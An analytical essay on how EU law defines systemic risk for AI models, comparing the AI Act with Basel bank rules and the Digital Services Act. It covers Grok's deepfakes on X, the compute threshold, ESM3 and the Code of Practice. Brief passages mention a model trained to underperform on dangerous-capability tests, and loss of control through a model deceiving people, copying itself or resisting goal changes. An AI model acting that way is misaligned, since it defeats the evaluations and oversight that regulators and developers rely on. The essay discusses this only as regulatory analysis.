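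The Basel text sets out no appeal for the bank. The EU, though, has put the method into law through a delegated regulation that tells national authorities how to identify these banks. It amended the regulation in 2021 to bring in Basel's revised method. In explaining an amendment, the European Commission noted that the EU rules closely follow Basel's and that the two lists had so far been identical. A bank that objects can at least challenge a public authority's decision in court. The equal weights are harder to challenge, because the people who chose them sit on an international committee outside the EU's institutions.

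The Financial Stability Board published its latest list of global systemically important banks on 25 November 2026. *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经, reports that the list has the same 29 banks as in 2025. BNP Paribas moved up a bucket and the Japanese group MUFG moved down one. The Board attributed this to changes in the banks' business, with the complexity indicators having the largest effect on scores.

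Banking law recognises that systemic risk can come from any part of the financial system, and separately uses a published cut-off to determine which banks carry the heaviest duties. Hacker and colleagues want the AI Act to make the same separation.

### Platforms as their own first assessors

The DSA also starts with a numerical threshold. Under Article 33, an online platform or search engine is "very large" if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and the Commission has formally designated it. The test does not depend on how advanced the service's technology is, so an old platform keeps its duties as long as it has enough users. Hacker and colleagues consider this an advantage over the AI Act. The Commission has also begun to designate AI services. Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* reports that ChatGPT was one of three additions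 that brought the number of designated companies to 28.

Article 34 requires these companies to assess systemic risks in four areas:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

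The list is not exhaustive, and further risks can qualify case by case, as Palumbo (2026) notes in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*. A company must repeat the assessment every year and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. On Palumbo's reading, the company can choose which risks to mitigate and how, subject to the Commission's supervision.

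Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, an independent auditor checks compliance every year at the platform's expense. Article 40 lets approved researchers obtain internal data to study systemic risks in the EU, and also requires platforms to give researchers access to some publicly accessible data. Article 55 of the AI Act requires neither a yearly outside audit nor access for researchers.

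The record of self-assessment so far is rather discouraging. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, concerns scam advertisements that users saw billions of times on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had identified the risk, but by the Commission's account it remained "largely unchanged" over the company's first four annual reports. Some of the advertisements used AI-generated images of public figures, a tactic that the Commission thinks Meta did not examine closely enough. Yearly audits evidently did not force a change either, perhaps because the DSA leaves so much room to argue about what counts as an adequate assessment.

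TikTok has received three sets of preliminary findings in 2026. The latest, in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, concerns the "rabbit hole effect". *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that the feed may respond to a user's past viewing by showing one video after another about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission faults TikTok for failing to assess that risk properly and failing to reduce it.

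These conclusions are all provisional. Each company may read the file and reply before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The company can challenge a final decision in the EU courts.

The Commission has also had to enforce researcher access. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing researchers' access to public data. It accepted the company's proposed remedies on 15 July 2026, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026).

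### Griffin's objection

The legal scholar Rachel Griffin has criticised the DSA for handing political choices to corporate risk managers. In Hacker and colleagues' summary, she argues that turning broad, value-laden concepts into concrete measures requires normative choices, and that regulators, platforms, campaigners and experts will struggle over who makes them. The language of risk tends to hide this by making the choices look technical.

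To limit the spread of false claims before an election, a platform could show all political posts to fewer people. That would probably work, but it would also hurt small parties that cannot afford advertising. Whether to accept this trade-off is a question about democracy on which reasonable people will disagree. Under the DSA, the company's compliance team answers it first and records the answer as a "mitigation measure" in a long report. Palumbo places this in a wider trend that scholars call "regulatory managerialism", in which the law hands regulatory work to the managers of private firms.

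More expertise may not settle such questions. Hacker and colleagues describe work by Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario on a "convergence problem", in which computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists can each model the same systemic risk legitimately but reach incompatible results, leaving regulators and platforms no principled way to choose between them.

Arguably, the company makes only the first judgement about what is systemic. In February 2026 the Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll because it thinks the feature can push users into "autopilot mode". Article 34 does not mention scrolling, although a recital recognises behavioural addiction as a possible harm. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) presents the finding as a test for every platform. TikTok called the finding "categorically false" and promised to use every available means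 to fight it. If the finding stands, a public authority will have overruled a company about what is systemic.

This answers part of Griffin's criticism, because the choice does not have to stay with the company. Commission officials can make it instead, and then perhaps judges, but they do so case by case, years after the law took effect. Parliament approved the four areas in Article 34 but does not help decide what they require of an infinite scroll. Still, officials can apply open wording, unlike a closed list, to products that did not exist when legislators wrote the law.

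### Sexualised images on X

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could use Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, to undress real people in photographs. Many of the victims were women, and some were children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate. Jaruszewski (2026) reported in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* that Grok was still producing sexualised images of well-known women and of minors on 7 January.

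The DSA's list of systemic risks fits the case well, and legislators did not need to foresee image generators for it to apply. The material involves illegal content, harm to minors, gender-based violence and several fundamental rights, and it spread on a platform that the Commission had already designated.

X's risk assessments failed. Vergnolle found that none of the company's three published annual risk reports mentions Grok or assesses it as a potential risk. Article 34 covers a platform's service and its "related systems", so a company could leave out a chatbot only by arguing that it is neither. Vergnolle examined the three forms in which Grok is available and concluded that each is one or the other. The reports also treat the protection of minors mostly as a matter of checking users' ages. In one of them, X calls child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rates its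 spread a "low risk item".

This is a clear example of Griffin's problem. X could choose which product to write about, so it did not have to win an argument about how much sexual abuse is tolerable.

Under the AI Act, the duty would fall on xAI, Grok's developer, as the provider of the model. It is doubtful that these images are a systemic risk under Article 3(65), mainly because the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and ordinary image models can produce fake nudes too. A better model might make them more convincing or easier to obtain, but xAI could answer that the harm was already widespread. The definition also concerns risks that spread "across the value chain", which Hacker and colleagues call vertical diffusion, whereas the images on X mostly spread horizontally, from user to user. Finally, classification applies to a particular model, and a chatbot's image generator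 may be separate from the language model that makes the company a leading developer.

A court could still include the case, because Recital 110 gives the spread of illegal content as an example of systemic risk and Grok's presence on X gave it enormous reach. But the DSA covers the case without such a broad reading.

If the images did count under both laws, Recital 118 of the AI Act would affect which duties mattered in practice. It covers AI models embedded in very large platforms or search engines. Because the DSA's risk rules already apply to those services, the recital treats the matching AI Act duties as met unless a model turns out to carry a significant systemic risk that the DSA does not cover. The aim of sparing companies from writing two reports about one risk is sensible enough.

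Under a literal reading of the recital, xAI could be presumed to have met its AI Act duties for Grok on the basis of an assessment that X never made. The recital's wording seems to require only that the DSA's rules apply to the platform. The exception for risks that the DSA does not cover would not help, since the DSA plainly covers illegal images of children. Palumbo, however, describes the presumption as following from *compliance* with the DSA's duties, and on that reading X's silence about Grok would leave nothing on which to base it. A court would probably prefer Palumbo's reading, because a recital cannot override the Act's binding articles, but the text should rule out the literal one.

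Hacker and colleagues want a combined assessment. The platform would examine how the model changes its existing risks, the developer would examine the model in the setting where people use it, and both would look for dangers that arise only from the combination. For Grok, that would have meant asking what happens when a tool that makes sexualised images is one click away from a mass audience.

The Commission is investigating X over Grok, separately from the case that led to the €120 million fine. In early December 2026, almost a year after the images spread, it had not reached a decision. Vergnolle calls the case a stress test for the DSA because the material is almost certainly illegal. If the Commission cannot impose consequences here, she expects it to struggle with disinformation or addictive design, where much more is open to dispute. She also notes that the US administration is pressing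 European regulators to enforce the DSA less.

The EU's new ban on AI nudification tools began to apply in the same week, and Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the existing one. She has a point about Grok on X, but the ban also covers small services that will never have 45 million users.

### What AI law can borrow

Parts of the banking approach would transfer to AI fairly easily. Legislators could define the risk broadly and use separate, published criteria to choose the companies with the heaviest duties. Regulators could calculate a model's share of users or of the products built on it, much as Basel's members calculate a bank's share of cross-border lending. They could also publish the totals so that a developer could work out its own share. A rule like the ESRB's ban on holding industry posts could apply to whoever revises the list of risks.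 AI law could take the yearly audit and researcher access from the DSA, although experience with Meta and X suggests that neither achieves much unless an authority is ready to act on the results.

Banking law's way of deciding which harms count is much harder to copy. Banking supervisors agree that their job is to protect financial stability, and they have a long record of its breakdowns. Hacker and colleagues trace the idea of systemic risk through studies of the bank runs of the 1930s, in which local failures set off others across the system, to refinements after 2008. When UBS had to rescue its rival Credit Suisse, a bank on the Basel list, in 2023, supervisors could compare what they had expected with what happened. People still argue about who should pay for a rescue, but they mostly agree that the goal is to prevent a chain of bank collapses.

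"Society as a whole", the broadest of the interests in Article 3(65), has no such agreed condition to preserve, and frontier AI has no comparable record of system-wide failures. Palumbo finds the same difficulty in both the DSA and the AI Act, since neither explains how a company should measure damage to values such as civic discourse or public security. The incident reports that Article 55 requires may in time supply some of the missing record, but they cannot settle how much weight each kind of harm should get. Basel's members were only comparing banks with other banks, whereas a single score for harm to society would require deciding how a distorted election compares with a hundred thousand unfair loan refusals.

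## The computing threshold and the Commission's power to classify models

The AI Act identifies general-purpose models with systemic risk mainly by one measure, the amount of computing used to train them. Banking supervisors, by comparison, use 13 indicators to decide which banks matter most to the financial system. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has high-impact capabilities. Its provider then has the duties in Article 55 unless it persuades the Commission that the model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

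### Two routes to classification

Under the first route, a model counts as a systemic-risk model as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, without anyone having to decide that it does. Article 51 provides for assessing those capabilities with "technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks, but the computing threshold is so far the only numerical test.

*Article 52*, reproduced on the European Commission's website, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. Companies reserve computing power well before they train a large model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore ask them to estimate the total before the main training run starts, so the AI Office may learn of a model before it has been trained.

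When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The provider has the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. It can submit benchmark results, or forecasts if training has not finished. If the Commission intends to reject the argument, it must first send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply.

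Under the guidelines, a provider cannot argue that its safeguards have removed the danger. The Commission holds that a model with good safeguards still poses risks, which its provider must keep managing. Hacker and colleagues would exclude such a model from the systemic-risk category.

The second route is designation by the Commission, which may use the criteria in Annex XIII to designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models on the first route. Prighter's *Annex XIII* first lists the number of parameters (the values that a model learns in training), the size or quality of the training data, computing power, and the types of input and output. Later criteria include autonomy, access to tools and reach. Under the Annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Carey adds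 a figure of one million end-users, but the Annex gives no number for them. The Annex also gives no weights for the criteria, so a developer, unlike a bank, cannot work out its result in advance.

A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt a designation. Under Article 90, it may send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level or meets the conditions in Article 51. An alert does not oblige the Commission to designate the model.

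The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Article 52 gives no such right to a provider whose model was classified by the first route, even if other models have long since surpassed it.

### Working out the compute

The guidelines offer a rule of thumb for large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (words or parts of words). For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

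Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. With 30 trillion tokens, the figure doubles to 1.8 × 10^25, and the provider must notify the Commission.

A provider can also calculate computing use from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. The larger run would take 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips about six weeks, based on the guidelines' figures for that chip (a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation).

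Either method is acceptable if the provider believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%. The smaller model's true figure could then be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, so a company could honestly report a model as below the threshold when it is above. The rule of thumb assumes a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters on every token. Many models use only some of their parameters at a time, and the full parameter count gives too high a result for them.

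### What the estimate misses

Multiplying a model's parameters by its training tokens gave a fair measure of training compute when most training consisted of processing text. Developers now do much more to train a model, so the guidelines have to specify which activities count toward the threshold.

| Use of computing power | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Main training run and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data the developer discards | Yes |
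| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training a larger model that then teaches this one | No |
| Training separate "reward models" that grade answers | No |
| Safety testing and failed experiments | No |

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training updates it to repeat what led to the good ones. The guidelines' annex on compute does not name this technique, but its general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The compute used for both the attempts and the updates should therefore count.

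Whether a model crosses the threshold can depend on whether its synthetic training data is public. Suppose a model with 300 billion parameters generates 2.5 trillion of a smaller model's 15 trillion training tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, that adds 1.5 × 10^24 operations and brings the smaller model's total to 1.05 × 10^25, just over the threshold. If the company publishes the data, the extra compute no longer counts and the model falls below the threshold, although it is exactly as capable. The Commission excludes this compute because a developer may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public data.

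Computing power that a model uses to answer questions does not count either, because Recital 111, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, refers to activities "prior to deployment". Many current models work through a problem at length before they answer, and often do better with more time. Carey warns that developers could shift effort from training to answering, making models more capable while their training compute falls.

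The biggest gap in the threshold is probably distillation, in which developers train a small model on a large model's outputs. The small model may perform almost as well as the large one, but the compute used to train the large model doesn't count towards the small model's total.

### The case for a crude measure

In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) criticise the threshold but also set out the case for it. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. These can do more damage if misused, and more people come to depend on them. Compute is also a fairly objective measure that outsiders can verify and developers know early. The paper was written for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, in a project that Amazon and Microsoft supported.

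Timing matters most, because benchmark scores are available only once there is a model to test. According to Recital 111, some capabilities may become clear only after release. A company might also train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous skills, but hiding 10,000 chips running for six weeks would be much harder.

Meyers and colleagues object that a proxy draws attention away from what it stands for. Companies and officials argue about how to count operations, and some companies may design their training to stay under the threshold. The threshold can also catch a large but harmless model and miss a small, dangerous one. Meyers and colleagues expect distillation, better data and reinforcement learning to make such misses more common.

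These objections would be decisive if compute alone determined classification, but Articles 51 and 52 use it as a first filter and allow corrections in both directions. Companies have a strong reason to contest classification but no similar reason to seek it, so the Commission or the panel must find models below the threshold that may warrant it, gather evidence and make the case. In practice, the threshold probably influences classification more than the legal text suggests.

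### How many models, and will the line move?

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published one, so outsiders rely on estimates. Carey put the number of models above 10^25 at about 25 in 2025. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reports second-hand that the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 by May 2026, but this figure is unreliable because the same website gave 12 a month earlier. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens more to pass the threshold within months, so the number today is probably well above 30. None of these figures shows how many models the Commission treats as posing systemic risk.

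The threshold dates from 2023. If the computing power used in the largest training runs grows fourfold each year, a threshold that matched those runs in 2023 would be 64 times too low to match them in 2026. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) described an internal Commission note that prioritised reviewing the threshold and set aside work on systemic-risk criteria. Two months later, the Commission had still not committed to a change.

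The legislators did not change Article 51 in July 2026. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July still sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations, and there is no sign of a delegated act or new guidelines since then. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, but lets it judge when that is. Parliament and the Council can object to a delegated act only after the Commission has adopted one.

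The Commission could also in effect raise the threshold company by company, and less visibly, by accepting providers' arguments for exceptions. When it considers such an argument, it looks at whether the model is among the most advanced at the time and how far it exceeds the threshold. A provider whose model was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 floating-point operations therefore has a better argument each year, as the most advanced models improve.

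### ESM3, a protein model below the line

The American company EvolutionaryScale released ESM3, a model for designing proteins, in 2024. A scientist supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. This is useful for developing vaccines and treatments, but it might also help someone develop a biological weapon.

In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that the EU should apply the systemic-risk duties to ESM3. They divided a biological attack into seven steps, from intention to release, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and based on the model's documentation, not on measurements. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools add little real-world risk. Their evidence is a reason to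 make the developer investigate, as Article 55 would, but it does not show that ESM3 is dangerous.

Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10^24 operations to the smallest of ESM3's three versions, which has 1.4 billion parameters and which anyone can download. That figure is too high, because the rule of thumb gives about 6.5 × 10^21 for a model of that size trained on the 771 billion tokens they cite. The higher figure fits the 98-billion-parameter version, if its training went through the data a little more than twice.

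The correction matters because Qureshi and colleagues worry most about the small version. Its training compute is about a fifteenth of the guidelines' threshold for presuming that a model is general-purpose. The largest version exceeds that threshold and has roughly a ninth of the compute needed to reach the systemic-risk threshold, but users can access it only through the company's service, which has safety filters.

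ESM3's compute alone would not prevent the Commission from designating it. Annex XIII lists biological sequences as an example of a relevant input or output, and it allows the state of the art to be judged separately for each type of model. ESM3 could therefore count as advanced for a protein model without matching a chatbot.

However, the Commission can designate only a *general-purpose* model. Under the guidelines, the criterion is whether a model generates language, or makes images or video from text, and models of "physical systems" are an example of those that normally don't qualify. Qureshi and colleagues reply that ESM3 performs many different tasks within biology, and that Recital 98 treats models with at least a billion parameters and broad training as general.

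The Act's definition is a bigger obstacle than the guidelines, which allow exceptions and which the Commission can rewrite. The definition requires "significant generality" and a "wide range of distinct tasks". Predicting a protein's shape and designing a new protein are distinct tasks to a biologist, but a judge might see a model that does both as one specialised tool. The reference to biological sequences supports Qureshi and colleagues' argument, though it could also mean a general model that happens to handle such data.

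They would like the Commission to designate ESM3 and then revise the guidelines. Revising the guidelines first seems safer, because EU courts expect the Commission to follow its own guidelines or justify a departure. They also discuss a more robust remedy, amending Article 51 so that a model can qualify under Annex XIII without being general-purpose. That amendment would need the approval of Parliament and the Council.

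### Technical questions and policy choices

How many operations a training run used is a technical question, and researchers can improve the empirical evidence on whether compute predicts dangerous abilities. The Commission's science service, the JRC, set up a pool of experts to advise on such matters, and one of their six reports deals with compute thresholds (JRC, 2025).

Choosing a threshold partly means deciding which mistake is worse. A lower threshold would miss fewer dangerous models but impose costs on the providers of more harmless ones. Meyers and colleagues infer that the legislators worried more about missing dangerous models, because the Act makes it easier to add a model to the category than to remove it. The French and German governments seem to worry more about costs. With better measurement, both sides could estimate how many mistakes of each kind to expect, but they could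 still disagree about how many missed models to accept in exchange for a lighter burden on industry.

The guidelines' lower threshold, 10^23 for general-purpose models, reflects a policy choice that the arithmetic alone doesn't show. The Commission based the threshold on calculations for eight example models with roughly a billion parameters. A footnote explains that it had consulted on a different value and then removed several examples with less compute. Academics and non-profit groups had trained those models for research, and the Commission considered them unrepresentative of models that "should be in scope". So it decided who should have duties before it calculated the number that identifies them. Sparing university researchers is a reasonable policy.

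### The limits on delegated acts

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the Commission to amend or supplement only "non-essential elements" of a law. In 2012 the Court of Justice annulled a Council measure on intercepting boats at the EU's sea borders, and held that rules are essential if they require political choices between conflicting interests.

The Commission can cross this boundary even by choosing a measurement method. In 2018 the EU's General Court annulled a delegated regulation on energy labels for vacuum cleaners after Dyson challenged it. The Commission had prescribed tests with an empty dust container, but the court held that the underlying directive required tests as close as possible to actual use and that this requirement was an essential element of the directive.

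Raising the AI threshold to 10^26 would probably survive such a challenge. Recital 111 calls the present figure an "initial threshold", and Article 51 allows changes that keep it in line with the state of the art. But the Commission would have to justify the change with evidence about models, because Article 51 does not list relief for European companies as a reason. Nor could the Commission set the threshold so high that no model reached it, because that would disable the presumption on which the upper tier depends.

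Some benchmarks the Commission could add would fit Article 51 better than others. A test of hacking skill fits well because it measures a capability. A test of how often a model gives discriminatory answers measures a harm, and a weak model might do worse on it than a strong one. Using that test to classify models would change what the category is about, which is arguably a decision for legislators. Choosing between two capability tests, such as one for hacking and one for political persuasion, is also political because it affects which dangers bring a model into the category. A court would probably leave that choice to the Commission, since Article 51 expressly lets it add benchmarks and judges rarely second-guess complex technical assessments.

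Parliament and Council normally have three months to object to a delegated act, can extend that by another three, and can withdraw the Commission's power to adopt such acts. They have no such veto over guidelines, even though the decision not to count a teacher model's compute may affect more companies than a modest change in the threshold. The Commission could not use a delegated act to cover ESM3 by removing the general-purpose requirement, because the Act does not let it amend that definition. It could achieve nearly the same effect with new guidelines that treated protein sequences as a kind of language, unless the Court of Justice rejected that reading.

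## The Code of Practice and its list of four risks

A provider whose model crosses the computing threshold has extra duties, but Article 51 does not specify which dangers it should look for. Most leading developers rely for this on the Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Code's safety and security chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Early drafts also listed large-scale discrimination, but the final text leaves each signatory to decide whether discrimination by its model is a systemic risk.

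### Thirteen drafters and a thousand commenters

In September 2024, the Commission appointed 13 independent experts to draft the Code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, three of which dealt with systemic risk. Matthias Samwald, of the Medical University of Vienna, led the group on identifying and assessing risks. Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the group on companies' internal governance. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chapter's drafters describe their background as "industry, academia, and policymaking".

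More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed to the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. Companies, academics and campaign groups could comment in writing on three drafts and attend online meetings, and the chairs then decided what to change. Participants could argue for including a risk but had no vote on the text, so Carey overstates their power when he says the definition was delegated to them.

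During the drafting rounds, the AI Office also invited companies that develop general-purpose models to separate workshops with the chairs, because they would have to apply the Code. That is a decent reason to ask them whether a test is feasible, since few others have ever run one on a frontier model, but a much weaker reason to give them a separate hearing on which harms matter.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, criticised both this access and the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the groups were taking a complaint about the consultancies' conflicts of interest to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. Although the consultancies did not choose the risks, thirteen part-time experts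 cannot easily absorb comments from a thousand organisations without help, and whoever helps them has some influence over what they notice.

Industry had the opposite complaint, that the drafts required more than the Act does. Companies particularly disliked having to let outside evaluators test their models. The chairs made some concessions on detail. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained 16 commitments for providers of systemic-risk models and no key performance indicators, and it said stakeholders should not expect any in the final version. The final safety chapter has ten commitments. It still requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the signatory looks for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one.

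The drafters missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 by ten weeks. The Commission held no further general round of comments after the third draft in March, so most participants had no chance to respond to the final list of risks.

### Fundamental rights in the successive drafts

The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk alongside weapons and cyberattacks, and the December draft kept it. The third draft removed it. Carey points out that the third draft separated "selected" systemic risks, which developers had to consider, from other risks "for potential consideration", and moved fundamental rights to the optional group.

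Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission that a code of practice should not narrow what the legislators had agreed. Reporters Without Borders left the process because it thought the draft did too little to protect people's access to reliable information.

The final Code falls between the early drafts and the third. Discrimination did not return to the compulsory list, but signatories must now consider it. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that they must compile a list of possible systemic risks from five broad types, including risks to fundamental rights. A signatory may still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination. Carey's article came out a month after the final Code but still describes the Code as a draft, so his example of demotion is slightly out of date.

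### What Appendix 1 contains

The rules for finding systemic risks are in Appendix 1 of the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025). The appendix takes its five broad types of risk directly from the interests listed in Article 3(65). It gives examples of these types for a provider to consider where relevant, including privacy, non-discrimination, the environment, concentration of power, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. xAI has signed this chapter, so it must at least consider the kind of images that Grok produced on X.

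The appendix then describes what makes a risk systemic. The three essential characteristics are the conditions already in Article 3(65) on high-impact capabilities, market impact and spread across the value chain. Six "contributing" characteristics are not required, but a risk is more likely to be systemic if it grows with a model's capabilities, grows with its reach, materialises quickly, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or allows a few people or events to cause disproportionate harm. Carey traces several of these to the second and third drafts.

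A further part lists possible sources of risk, such as a model's skill at hacking, its tendency to deceive, its "discriminatory bias" and its number of users. Finally, the appendix specifies the four risks that every signatory must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.** The model makes it significantly easier to develop, obtain or use such weapons, or significantly increases the damage they could do. Accidents count too.
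- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model, perhaps because it deceives them, copies itself or resists changes to its goals.
- **Cyber offence.** The model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, especially through long conversations in which people cannot tell that anyone is influencing them.

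A signatory cannot argue that any of these four risks lacks an essential characteristic, because the drafters have already decided that all four qualify. The signatory decides for itself whether any other risk does.

### Running discrimination through the appendix

Suppose 3,000 recruitment firms use a new frontier model to summarise CVs. The summaries play down the experience of women who have taken a career break, and recruiters invite fewer of them to interviews.

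The provider has to put this on its list of possible systemic risks, because non-discrimination is one of the examples under fundamental rights. It then compares the risk with the characteristics in Appendix 1. A fair-minded compliance officer might fill in the form like this:

| Characteristic | Does it fit? |
|---|---|
| **Essential:** specific to high-impact capabilities | Disputed |
| **Essential:** significant impact on the Union market | Probably, if many women miss out on jobs that suit them |
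| **Essential:** spreads across the value chain | Yes, through the recruitment firms' products |
| Grows with capabilities | Unclear, since research on bias in larger models is mixed |
| Grows with reach | Yes |
| Materialises quickly | Yes, if the firms all switch to the new model at once |
| Sets off other risks | Perhaps, since lost income also affects credit and housing |
| Hard to reverse | Largely, because rejected applicants rarely learn the reason |
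| A few actors can cause disproportionate harm | Yes, since one developer's training choices affect every firm |

Hacker and colleagues argue that when many sectors depend on one model, its bias spreads through hiring, lending and content moderation together. They call this a monoculture effect. An applicant rejected by one prejudiced recruiter can try elsewhere, but when 3,000 firms use the same model, they may all share its bias.

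The outcome then depends on the first row of the table. If the previous model wrote equally biased summaries, the provider can say that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and end its analysis there. A campaigner could reply that Appendix 1 lists growth with capabilities separately, as a merely contributing characteristic, which would have little point if "specific to" already required newer models to be markedly more dangerous. The provider's lawyers could answer that the drafters defined the weapons and cyber risks in terms of "significantly" greater danger, so they must have meant to require a marked increase. Both arguments are reasonable, and the provider chooses between them when it writes its assessment.

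The provider could also blame its customers. The *Safety and Security Chapter* applies to models and not to the systems that other companies build on them, although it recognises that a provider should assess a model in context. Blaming a customer is fair if the bias appears only with one recruitment firm's instructions, but if it appears with all 3,000, the model is the most likely cause.

If the provider decides that the risk is not systemic, it has no further duty under the Code to test for it. In the model report it sends to the AI Office, the provider must describe how it identified risks, and the Office can question the reasoning. A rejected applicant may never see the report, because the Code requires providers to publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

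If the provider accepts that the risk is systemic, it must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, run tests, and decide how much discrimination is acceptable. The Code gives no figure for acceptable discrimination, so the provider proposes its own. If tests show that recruiters who use the summaries invite 50 of every 100 men and 42 of every 100 equally qualified women, the gap is eight percentage points, and the model passes if the provider's limit is ten points but fails if it is five.

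### How providers decide what is acceptable

Providers have the same freedom with the four compulsory risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a loop in which a provider identifies and analyses each risk, judges whether it is acceptable, adds safeguards if it is not, and repeats the process until every identified risk is acceptable. The Code regulates this judgement. For each compulsory risk, the provider must define measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty and explain why its approach keeps the risk acceptable. It may not release a model whose risks it has judged unacceptable.

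The Code does not specify where the tiers should be. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it, and the safety policies they had when the systemic-risk duties began in August 2025 show how much room that leaves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dated from April of that year and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2, from May. On biological weapons they compare as follows:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
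|---|---|---|
| Lower tier | Helps people with basic relevant training create known biological or chemical threats | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and use, such weapons |
| Baseline in the lower tier | Tools available in 2021 | No fixed year |
| Upper tier | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole production process with lab equipment | Substantially helps a moderately resourced state weapons programme |
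| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Not covered by these tiers | Covered by the same tiers |

The two companies' lower tiers are similar, probably because researchers at both worry about a competent amateur who until now lacked expert advice. The upper tiers describe rather different dangers, so a model could reach one company's upper tier without reaching the other's. OpenAI's fixed baseline is an advantage because small increases since 2021 add up, instead of each looking insignificant compared with the previous model.

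Neither document set a numerical limit on the acceptable probability of a biological attack. Both allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without them. This makes the acceptable level of risk depend partly on the least careful competitor, though there is some logic to it, since one company's safeguards cannot prevent an attack if the attacker can use another company's model.

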